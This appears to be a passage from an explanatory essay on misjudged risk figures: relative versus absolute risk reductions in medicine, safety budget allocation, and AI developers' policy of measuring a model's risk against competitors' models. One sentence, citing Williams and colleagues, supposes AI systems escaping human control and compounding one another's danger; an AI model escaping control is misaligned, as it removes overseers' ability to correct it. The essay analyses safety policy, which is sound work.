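In these studies, people misjudge an amount because of the proportion beside it, but they can also misjudge a trend because they change what they count. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did so even when the researchers warned them about the change or paid them to be consistent.

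The same thing happened with more serious judgements. People saw more neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and rejected more ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare. This is probably because people judge each case partly by comparing it with others they have seen recently.

Rating minor complaints as serious could hide part of a large fall in harm. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 complaints a month and correctly rates 500 as serious. Safety measures then reduce the serious complaints to 60, while minor ones rise to 940. If the team rates those 60 correctly but also rates 10% of the minor complaints as serious, it will report 154 serious complaints.

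| | Before | After, same standard | After, wider standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly serious complaints | 500 | 60 | 60 |
| Minor complaints rated serious | 0 | 0 | 94 |
| Reported as serious | 500 | 60 | 154 |

Serious complaints have fallen by 88%, but the report shows a fall of 69%. If the team rated 47% of minor complaints as serious, the report would show almost no improvement. The team could check for this by mixing unlabelled old complaints in with the new ones and seeing whether reviewers still rate the old ones the same way.

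A wider standard can be sensible. For example, a hospital that treats fewer heart attacks may have time for patients with milder symptoms. Treating them would mislead people only if the hospital also counted their symptoms as heart attacks.

Lyu and colleagues (2021) found the same widening with coloured dots when people received no feedback. When people learned after each answer whether they were right, the effect reversed, and they became more likely to miss the rare colour. So reviewers may undercount a rare harm if they soon discover their mistakes, and overcount it if they seldom do. We can't tell from the experiments how large either effect is in real safety work, where reviewers often have written definitions and more time to decide.

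### Is it always a mistake to look at the proportion?

If the aim is to save as many people as possible and the options differ in no other way, choosing to save 225 lives over 230 is a mistake, but choosing to save 10 of 10 over 10 of 100 isn't, because both options save the same number. In real decisions, the proportion may also help predict what will happen next. Curing all ten carriers of an infection could end an outbreak, while curing ten of a hundred would leave 90 people to spread it. With an endangered species, the fraction that survives may determine whether it can recover.

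Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered whether their students had reasons like these, such as that refugees in a large camp might catch the disease again or riot over scarce water. But only one of the 54 students in the first experiment mentioned riots, and seven mentioned infection, some of them as a reason to help the larger camp. In the second experiment, these dangers should have been worst in large camps with almost no clean water, but students marked down large camps just as much when 93% of the need was already met.

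A proportion can also suggest how well a programme works. In *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions*, Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2014) found that people were more motivated to help 56 of 60 victims than 56 of 560 because the help seemed more useful, not because they felt more sympathy. Someone who knows little about a programme might reasonably take a high success rate as a sign of competence. But once we know the programme will save 56 people at a given cost, the rate adds nothing to that benefit.

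The proportion of people helped may mislead decisions about future spending. If a programme has helped 7% of those in need, many of the rest may be as cheap to help as the first, whereas those who remain after it has helped 95% may be the hardest to reach. A low proportion can therefore mean either that a problem is intractable or that people have neglected it, and only evidence about costs and results can show which.

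There may also be moral reasons to care how a harm is distributed, for example if it falls on one family or one small town. Jenni and Loewenstein accept that some groups may matter morally, but point out that we can usually define the group to be almost any size. A disease that kills everyone in a susceptible 10% of the population causes as many deaths as one that kills 10% of a population in which everyone is susceptible. If nobody can tell in advance who is susceptible, each person's risk is also the same with either disease.

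One way to check whether a proportion adds information is to change the denominator while keeping the facts the same. The footbridge in Pittsburgh would have saved two people a year whether planners compared that number with deaths at the junction, in the region or across the state. If the project's priority depends on which comparison they print, the denominator is affecting the decision without adding any information about what the footbridge would do.

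## Should decisions rest on relative or absolute reductions?

To decide whether a defence is worth its cost, we need to know the absolute amount of harm it will prevent. But we usually have to predict that amount for people or places that nobody has studied, and the relative reduction is often the better basis for the prediction. Philosophers of medicine disagree about which figure researchers should report. The same issue arises when a government divides a safety budget, or when an AI company judges its model against its competitors' models.

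### Bias and causal strength

Sprenger and Stegenga (2017), in *Three Arguments for Absolute Outcome Measures*, argue that medical researchers should always report absolute measures. They cite a survey in which 75% of articles in medical and epidemiology journals reported only relative measures. Their arguments concern bias, causal strength and expected utility.

The argument from bias draws on the experiments in which doctors and patients favoured a drug described by its relative reduction. Sprenger and Stegenga attribute this preference to the *reference class fallacy*. People hear that a drug cuts heart problems by 34% and think that 34% of all patients benefit, when the figure refers only to patients who would otherwise have had heart problems. In the experiment by Malenka and colleagues, a drug halved a 50% risk of death, so it would prevent 25 deaths per 100 people treated, but about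 48% of participants thought it would prevent 50.

Those participants knew the baseline risk, so stating the baseline alongside a relative reduction doesn't always prevent the mistake. But a doctor could also state the risk with the drug, 25%, so nobody would have to calculate it. The argument is therefore a good reason not to quote a relative reduction alone, but a weaker reason to leave it out altogether.

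The argument from causal strength is about how effects combine. Suppose exercise prevents heart disease only by lowering blood pressure. Exercise lowers the chance of high blood pressure from 40% to 20%, and high blood pressure raises the chance of heart disease from 10% to 30%. Each link has an absolute effect of 20 percentage points. Multiplying them gives 4 points, which is exactly how much exercise lowers the chance of heart disease, from 18% to 14%.

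Relative reductions don't combine this way. In the example, exercise halves the chance of high blood pressure, and avoiding high blood pressure cuts the chance of heart disease by two thirds. Overall, heart disease falls by 22%. If exercise instead lowered the chance of high blood pressure from 80% to 40%, both relative reductions would be the same, but heart disease would fall by 31%.

Sprenger and Stegenga also object that a relative measure can make a drug seem to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack from 10% to 5% and does nothing for migraines, which half of all patients get. The risk of having both falls from 5% to 2.5%. The relative reduction is still 50%, but the absolute reduction shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5. A company could truthfully advertise that its drug halves the risk of "heart attacks with migraine", and some customers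 would conclude that it helps with migraines.

### When is a treatment worth its cost?

The argument from expected utility is the most important for decisions. Suppose a patient must choose between treatment A and an alternative B, which may be another treatment or nothing at all. The calculation uses these quantities:

- p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of the harm under each option.
- u is the value of escaping the harm, and u′ is the lower value of suffering it.
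- a and b are the costs of the options, including side effects, and A costs more.

The expected utility of each option is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, minus its cost:

EU(A) = (1 − p(A)) × u + p(A) × u′ − a = u − p(A) × (u − u′) − a

EU(B) = (1 − p(B)) × u + p(B) × u′ − b = u − p(B) × (u − u′) − b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

EU(A) − EU(B) = (p(B) − p(A)) × (u − u′) − (a − b)

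The patient should choose A if this is positive, which means:

p(B) − p(A) > (a − b) ÷ (u − u′)

The left side is the absolute risk reduction. The right side is the extra cost of A divided by how much worse it is to suffer the harm than to escape it. (Sprenger and Stegenga write the rule for a good outcome such as recovery, but escaping a harm is also a good outcome.)

Statins cut the risk of events such as heart attacks by about 20%. If a patient considers ten years of pills and side effects one hundredth as bad as such an event, taking statins is worthwhile for that patient only if it lowers their ten-year risk by more than 1 percentage point.

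| Risk over ten years without the drug | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 0.2 points | No |
| 5% | 20% | 1 point | Break-even |
| 20% | 20% | 4 points | Yes |

All three patients have the same costs, values and relative reduction, but they shouldn't all make the same choice, so the relative reduction alone isn't enough to decide. The absolute reduction is the relative reduction times the baseline risk, so a patient also needs to know whether the baseline is above the break-even point of 5% (1 point ÷ 20%). Sprenger and Stegenga prove this generally, by showing that the baseline could lie on either side of the break-even point.

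The number needed to treat is one divided by the absolute reduction, so a decision can rest on either. A patient who would accept the pills for a 1-in-100 chance of avoiding a heart attack should take them if the number needed to treat is below 100.

### The traveller's vaccine

Hoefer and Krauss (2021), in *Measures of effectiveness in medical research*, defend reporting both relative and absolute reductions. They imagine a traveller visiting a region with an outbreak of a rare disease that kills people or disables them for life. A vaccine with few or no known side effects would cut her risk of catching it from 1.5% to 0.3%. If her doctor mentions only that the vaccine reduces the chance of infection by 1.2%, she might decide not to have it. She would be more likely to have it if she also heard that it removes 80% of the risk.

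In *Red herrings about relative measures*, Stegenga replies that Hoefer and Krauss never address the argument from expected utility, and that their own example fits it. Any reduction justifies the vaccine if it is free and harmless, but if it costs money or can do harm, the traveller needs the absolute reduction to weigh against that. Stegenga adds that a figure isn't worth reporting just because it leads people to better choices, since deception can do that too.

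Stegenga is right about the decision itself. A traveller who would pay $1 million to avoid certain infection should, by the expected-utility rule, pay up to $12,000 for the vaccine, and she can work this out without using the 80% figure. The comparison with deception is less convincing, because the 80% is true. The doctor's wording is also part of the problem, since "reduces the chance by 1.2%" could mean a fall from 1.5% to 1.48%. The Covid-19 vaccine's "0.84%" is ambiguous in the same way. Giving both risks, 1.5% without the vaccine and 0.3% with it, would avoid the ambiguity.

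The two sides also argue about alendronate, a drug for weak bones. Stegenga called it "barely effective" in an earlier paper because it cut hip fractures from 2% to 1% over four years. Hoefer and Krauss object that the trial mainly studied spinal fractures, which fell from 15% to 8%. Stegenga answers that the hip figures were accurate and only illustrated the difference between the two measures. The drug cut both kinds of fracture by about half, but 100 women would have to take it to prevent one hip fracture, compared with about 14 to prevent one spinal fracture. Judging the drug by hip fractures alone would therefore leave out much of its benefit.

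Hoefer and Krauss give a stronger example, an imagined HIV vaccine that is 95% effective. Far fewer than 1% of people catch HIV, so the average absolute reduction would be tiny. But this average would be little use to someone at much higher risk. A person with a 10% risk could multiply it by 95% to find that the vaccine would lower their risk by 9.5 percentage points.

Professional guidance differs too. The *New England Journal of Medicine* asks for both measures. The British drug industry's code lets companies quote an absolute risk alone, but not a relative one. Trial reports often meet neither standard. Stegenga cites an analysis of the six most-cited medical journals, which found that trials with yes-or-no outcomes reported absolute measures only about a third of the time.

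### Comparing treatments from different trials

Sprenger and Stegenga's proof covers a choice between a treatment and the alternative it was tested against. Jäntgen points out in *How to measure effect sizes for rational decision-making* that patients often have to choose between two treatments that researchers tested in separate trials. Suppose drug A lowered the risk of a stroke from 20% to 15% in one trial, and drug B lowered it from 6% to 3% in another. Drug A had the larger absolute reduction, 5 points compared with 3, but the patients who took B had the lower risk.

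The patient needs the difference between the risk with A and the risk with B. Whether the reported reductions are enough to calculate it depends on what the patient knows about the baseline risks in the two trials:

- **Both baselines are known.** Either measure is enough, because the patient can use it to calculate the risk with each drug.
- **The baselines are known to be equal, but not what they are.** Absolute reductions are enough, because subtracting one from the other gives the difference. Relative reductions usually aren't. If A cuts the risk by 50% and B by 30%, the difference is 4 points at a baseline of 20% but only 0.4 points at a baseline of 2%.
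- **Nothing is known about the baselines.** Neither measure is enough.

The one exception is a choice between two drugs that cost the same and have equally bad side effects. The patient then only needs to know which lowers the risk more, and relative reductions from trials with equal baselines are enough for that. Jäntgen considers such cases rare.

In Jäntgen's analysis, absolute measures are therefore never worse than relative ones, and sometimes better. Sprenger and Stegenga's more general conclusion had implied that absolute measures are always enough, but Jäntgen argues that they sometimes are not. Stegenga welcomed this qualification. Jäntgen suggests that researchers always report either absolute reductions or the risks used to calculate them.

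Jäntgen deliberately simplifies by assuming that a patient's risks match those in the trials. In the stroke example, this assumption would favour B, since 3% is lower than 15%. But the people who took A may have been older or sicker to begin with than those who took B. To make a sensible choice, the patient would have to predict what each drug would do for someone like them.

### Predicting an effect at a new baseline

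Meder and colleagues use the Pfizer-BioNTech trial to predict how many of 1,000 vaccinated healthcare workers would fall ill if 10% would do so without the vaccine. In the trial, the vaccine's absolute reduction was 0.84 percentage points and its relative reduction was 95%. If the absolute reduction stays the same, 9.16% of the workers will still fall ill, or about 92 people. If the relative reduction stays the same, 0.5% will, or 5 people.

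| Baseline risk | Predicted risk if the absolute reduction is constant | Predicted risk if the relative reduction is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −0.34% | 0.025% |
| 0.88% (the trial) | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 9.16% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 99.16% | 5% |

The predictions agree only at the trial's own baseline. Below a baseline of 0.84%, a constant absolute reduction predicts a negative risk, which is impossible. Meder and colleagues show that each prediction follows from a different causal model. In the first, which gives a constant absolute reduction, the vaccine subtracts a fixed amount from the risk regardless of the other causes of illness. In the second, the vaccine blocks a fixed fraction of the infections that would otherwise occur. The second model is much closer to how people think vaccines work.

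A constant absolute reduction is more plausible for other defences. The invented town's smoke alarms prevent 20 injuries a year no matter how many injuries have other causes, so assuming a constant relative reduction in all injuries would predict their effect badly. Meder and colleagues stress that the right measure depends on how the defence works. A vaccine's relative effect can also change, for example if it protects older people less well.

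### When does a relative effect carry over?

*Choice of effect measure, extrapolation, and decision-making in patient care* accepts Sprenger and Stegenga's proof and Jäntgen's analysis but denies that they show absolute measures to be better in practice. The rule for choosing a treatment requires the absolute reduction among the people who will receive it. A trial measures the absolute reduction among its own participants, and that reduction varies with baseline risk even if the treatment works in exactly the same way for everyone.

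An example from the epidemiologist Huitfeldt shows this for something harmful. Researchers who don't know how Russian roulette works test its effect on the risk of death. One of the revolver's six chambers holds a bullet, so a player who would otherwise have survived has a 1-in-6 chance of dying. In a population where 1% would have died anyway, 17.5% of players die (1% + 99% ÷ 6). The researchers then predict the death rate among players in a population where 10% would have died anyway. The correct figure is 25% (10% + 90% ÷ 6).

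| Effect assumed constant | Result in the first population | Predicted deaths in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute increase in the risk of death | 16.5 points | 26.5% |
| Risk of death with the game ÷ risk without it | 17.5 | 175% |
| Chance of survival with the game ÷ chance without it | 5/6 | 25% |

Only the ratio of survival chances gives the right answer, because the game can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, and five sixths of them survive it. The ratio of death risks, also a relative measure, does worst and implies more deaths than there are people.

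For a defence, the ratio of risks is the one that can carry over. A vaccine can prevent illness only in people who would otherwise have become ill. If it never makes anyone ill, everyone who falls ill despite the vaccine would also have fallen ill without it. Therefore:

risk with the vaccine ÷ risk without it = fraction of would-be cases that still occur

In the Covid-19 trial this fraction was about 5%. It will be the same in another population if the vaccine protects the same proportion of the people who would otherwise have become cases, however many there are. The statistician Mindel Sheps noticed the general pattern in 1958, and Huitfeldt and colleagues formalised it in 2018. If something only increases a risk, we should compare the chances of escaping the harm with and without it. If it only reduces a risk, we should compare the chances of suffering the harm. If a drug prevents some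 strokes but causes others, neither ratio has this simple meaning.

This makes the relative reduction easier to adjust for a new population. Researchers adjusting an absolute reduction have to allow for every cause of the illness that differs between the two populations, such as crowding, season and age. With a relative reduction, they need to allow only for differences in how well the vaccine works, and can estimate the new baseline by counting cases. *Choice of effect measure* cites studies finding that absolute effects vary more between populations than ratios do, but acknowledges that this evidence is open to dispute.

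Multiplying the healthcare workers' baseline risk of 10% by the relative reduction of 95% gives an absolute reduction of 9.5 percentage points, which is the number to compare with the cost of the vaccine. About 11 workers would need the vaccine to prevent one case, compared with 119 people in the trial.

Sometimes the wrong prediction still leads to the right decision. Using the trial's absolute reduction can lead us to adopt a treatment wrongly only if it overstates the true reduction by at least:

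absolute reduction in the trial − reduction needed to justify the cost

Suppose vaccination is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of illness by more than 0.5 percentage points. The trial's reduction of 0.84 points is above that threshold. This figure greatly understates the reduction among the healthcare workers, but vaccinating them is the right decision with either figure. On an island where only 0.3% of people would fall ill without the vaccine, vaccination would lower the risk by about 0.29 points. Anyone who relied on the trial's figure there would wrongly conclude that vaccination was worth the cost.

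Much of the disagreement about reporting disappears if researchers publish the risk with the treatment and the risk without it. Readers can calculate both reductions from those two numbers, and *Choice of effect measure* recommends reporting both risks wherever possible. Knowing both risks also helps people who don't value every percentage point equally. Someone might pay more to lower a risk from 1% to zero than from 40% to 39%, but the absolute reduction alone wouldn't distinguish the two, because it is one percentage point in both cases. Meder and colleagues cite research in which members of the public preferred to see both risks.

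### Where should the next million dollars go?

Setting a budget requires the same comparison of harm prevented with cost. In the Safety Improvement Paradox, accidents with robots did 60 units of harm and attacks did 1. Suppose a safety agency can choose among three projects that each cost $1 million.

| Project | Harm from the source | Source's share of all harm | Relative reduction in that source | Harm prevented |
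|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block attacks | 1 unit | 1.6% | 90% | 0.9 units |
| Train users | 60 units | 98.4% | 0.5% | 0.3 units |
| Fit better sensors | 60 units | 98.4% | 5% | 3 units |

If the agency had to choose between the first two projects, it should block attacks, which prevents three times as much harm for the same money, even though accidents cause 60 times as much harm. If it could also fit better sensors, it should do that first, although the relative reduction is only 5%. The agency should rank projects by harm prevented per dollar, because neither a source's share of harm nor the relative reduction gives the right order in every case.

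"Harm prevented" here means the fall in total harm after everyone has responded. If blocked attackers would do 0.7 units of harm by other means, the first project prevents only 0.2 units and ranks below user training. For harms that can happen to a person only once, the agency should also not count people whom another danger would have killed anyway.

Failure-First recommends dividing research effort in proportion to expected harm, which would give accidents 98.4% of the budget. This split is optimal if each doubling of spending on a source removes a fixed fraction of its original harm, and that fraction is the same for every source. Under that assumption, if a source does harm h and receives x dollars, the next dollar prevents an amount of harm proportional to h ÷ x. The budget is best when the next dollar would prevent equal harm everywhere, which happens when x is proportional to h.

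Under other assumptions, the proportional rule can waste a lot of money. Suppose every $1 million spent on a source halves its remaining harm. With a budget of $3 million, the best plan is to spend everything on accidents, which leaves 8.5 units of harm in total. The proportional rule does almost as well, leaving 8.7. But with $10 million it leaves about twice as much harm as necessary:

| Division of $10 million | Spent on accidents | Spent on attacks | Total harm left |
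|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $5 million | $5 million | 1.91 units |
| Proportional to initial harm | $9.84 million | $0.16 million | 0.96 units |
| Best | $7.95 million | $2.05 million | 0.48 units |

The best plan spends the first $5.9 million on accidents, which reduces their harm to 1 unit. The two sources are then equally harmful, so the rest is split equally between them. The proportional rule keeps giving accidents the larger share because it is based on the harm each source did at the start.

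Expected harm is still a reasonable starting point when nobody knows what each project would achieve, because there is usually more harm to prevent from a large source. Ord meant his similar suggestion for existential risks to apply in that situation. But once an agency has even rough evidence about costs and effects, it should use that evidence. If it learned that attacks were three times as easy to reduce as accidents, then under the assumption that makes the proportional rule right, it should spend three times as much per unit of harm on attacks. Their share of the budget would be about 5% instead of 1.6%.

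### Judging an AI model against its competitors

AI companies make a similar choice when they decide how strictly to safeguard a model. They can consider all the harm it might do, or only its *marginal risk*, the harm it would add beyond what people can already do without it. Marginal risk is an absolute difference, but its size depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines what happens when companies use a competitor's model as the baseline.

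They found that, as of October 2025, the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all made at least some reference to this idea. The clauses vary widely. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. OpenAI allows itself to relax safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must first rigorously confirm this and judge that total risk won't rise meaningfully. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

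There is a good case for the rule. The benefit of a safeguard is the harm it prevents that would otherwise have happened. If a terrorist could get the same help from another company's model, blocking the request may prevent nothing, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially useful for risks beyond those that existing tools already pose. A cautious company may also worry that strict safeguards would slow it down and leave less careful competitors in the lead.

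Williams and colleagues accept this reasoning in principle but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know how capable a competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and competitors keep much of this secret. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter safeguards while still unsure whether the model was capable enough to require them.

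Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards to a competitor's level leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely because different models have different strengths.

Accidents are harder to excuse this way, because they increase with the number of users. Suppose two chatbots each have 10 million users. One gives dangerous health advice to 1 in 10,000 of them each year and harms 1,000 people. The other has better safeguards, gives such advice to 1 in 100,000 and harms 100. If the second company weakens its safeguards to the first one's standard, the total number of people harmed each year rises from 1,100 to 2,000, even though its chatbot is no worse than one that was already available.

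The risk that AI systems will escape human control can also add up. Williams and colleagues note that if one model has a 1% chance of escaping, two such models could double the risk, and escaped systems might also make one another more dangerous.

### Small steps and shared responsibility

Total risk can also grow through a series of small increases. Suppose a company may release any model that is up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten releases at that limit, the riskiest model is 2.6 times as risky as the original, and after 25 it is almost 11 times as risky, though every release met the standard. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would make the growth visible.

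OpenAI's condition is that its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's, which limits how far it can follow a careless competitor. But that competitor's safeguards still set the minimum, and if the competitor weakens them further, others may follow. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had more fatal crashes.

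Marginal risk can be zero for every company while the total risk is enormous. Williams and colleagues compare this to a miner who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could truthfully argue that the miner would have become ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all five liable. A standard that Meta published in 2025 has the same problem, because it treats a model's risk as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had equally dangerous models, the standard might not treat either model's risk as critical.

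Two companies can both judge marginal risk correctly and still get stuck without safeguards. Suppose their models are equally capable, safeguards cost each company 5 units, and a terrorist needs only one model without safeguards to cause 100 units of harm. If one company has no safeguards, the other's prevent nothing, so the other saves 5 units by dropping them. If one company has safeguards, the other's prevent all 100 units of harm. The companies could therefore both end up with safeguards, at a total loss of 10, or both without them, at a total loss of 100, and neither can move from the second outcome to the first by acting alone.

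Anthropic gives a similar reason for changing its own policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. It replaced that approach in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July describes catastrophic risk as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

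Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to take alone. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, notes that earlier versions of the policy also let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The change still matters, because under the old policy Anthropic aimed to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did.

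The policy also commits Anthropic to following the stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In the two-company example, such a promise from both companies could move them from no safeguards to full safeguards. It would work only if each could check what the other was doing, which is the same difficulty that Williams and colleagues find with lowering safeguards. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety of all leading developers' systems.

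Outsiders would also need to know the total risk. Anthropic has committed to publishing regular Risk Reports that assess the overall risk from its models. thezvi explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports should reveal when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from other companies' models. For one threshold, on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests assessing a model against a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Competitors' later releases can't make a model look safer by that comparison, though they may still affect which safeguards Anthropic adopts.
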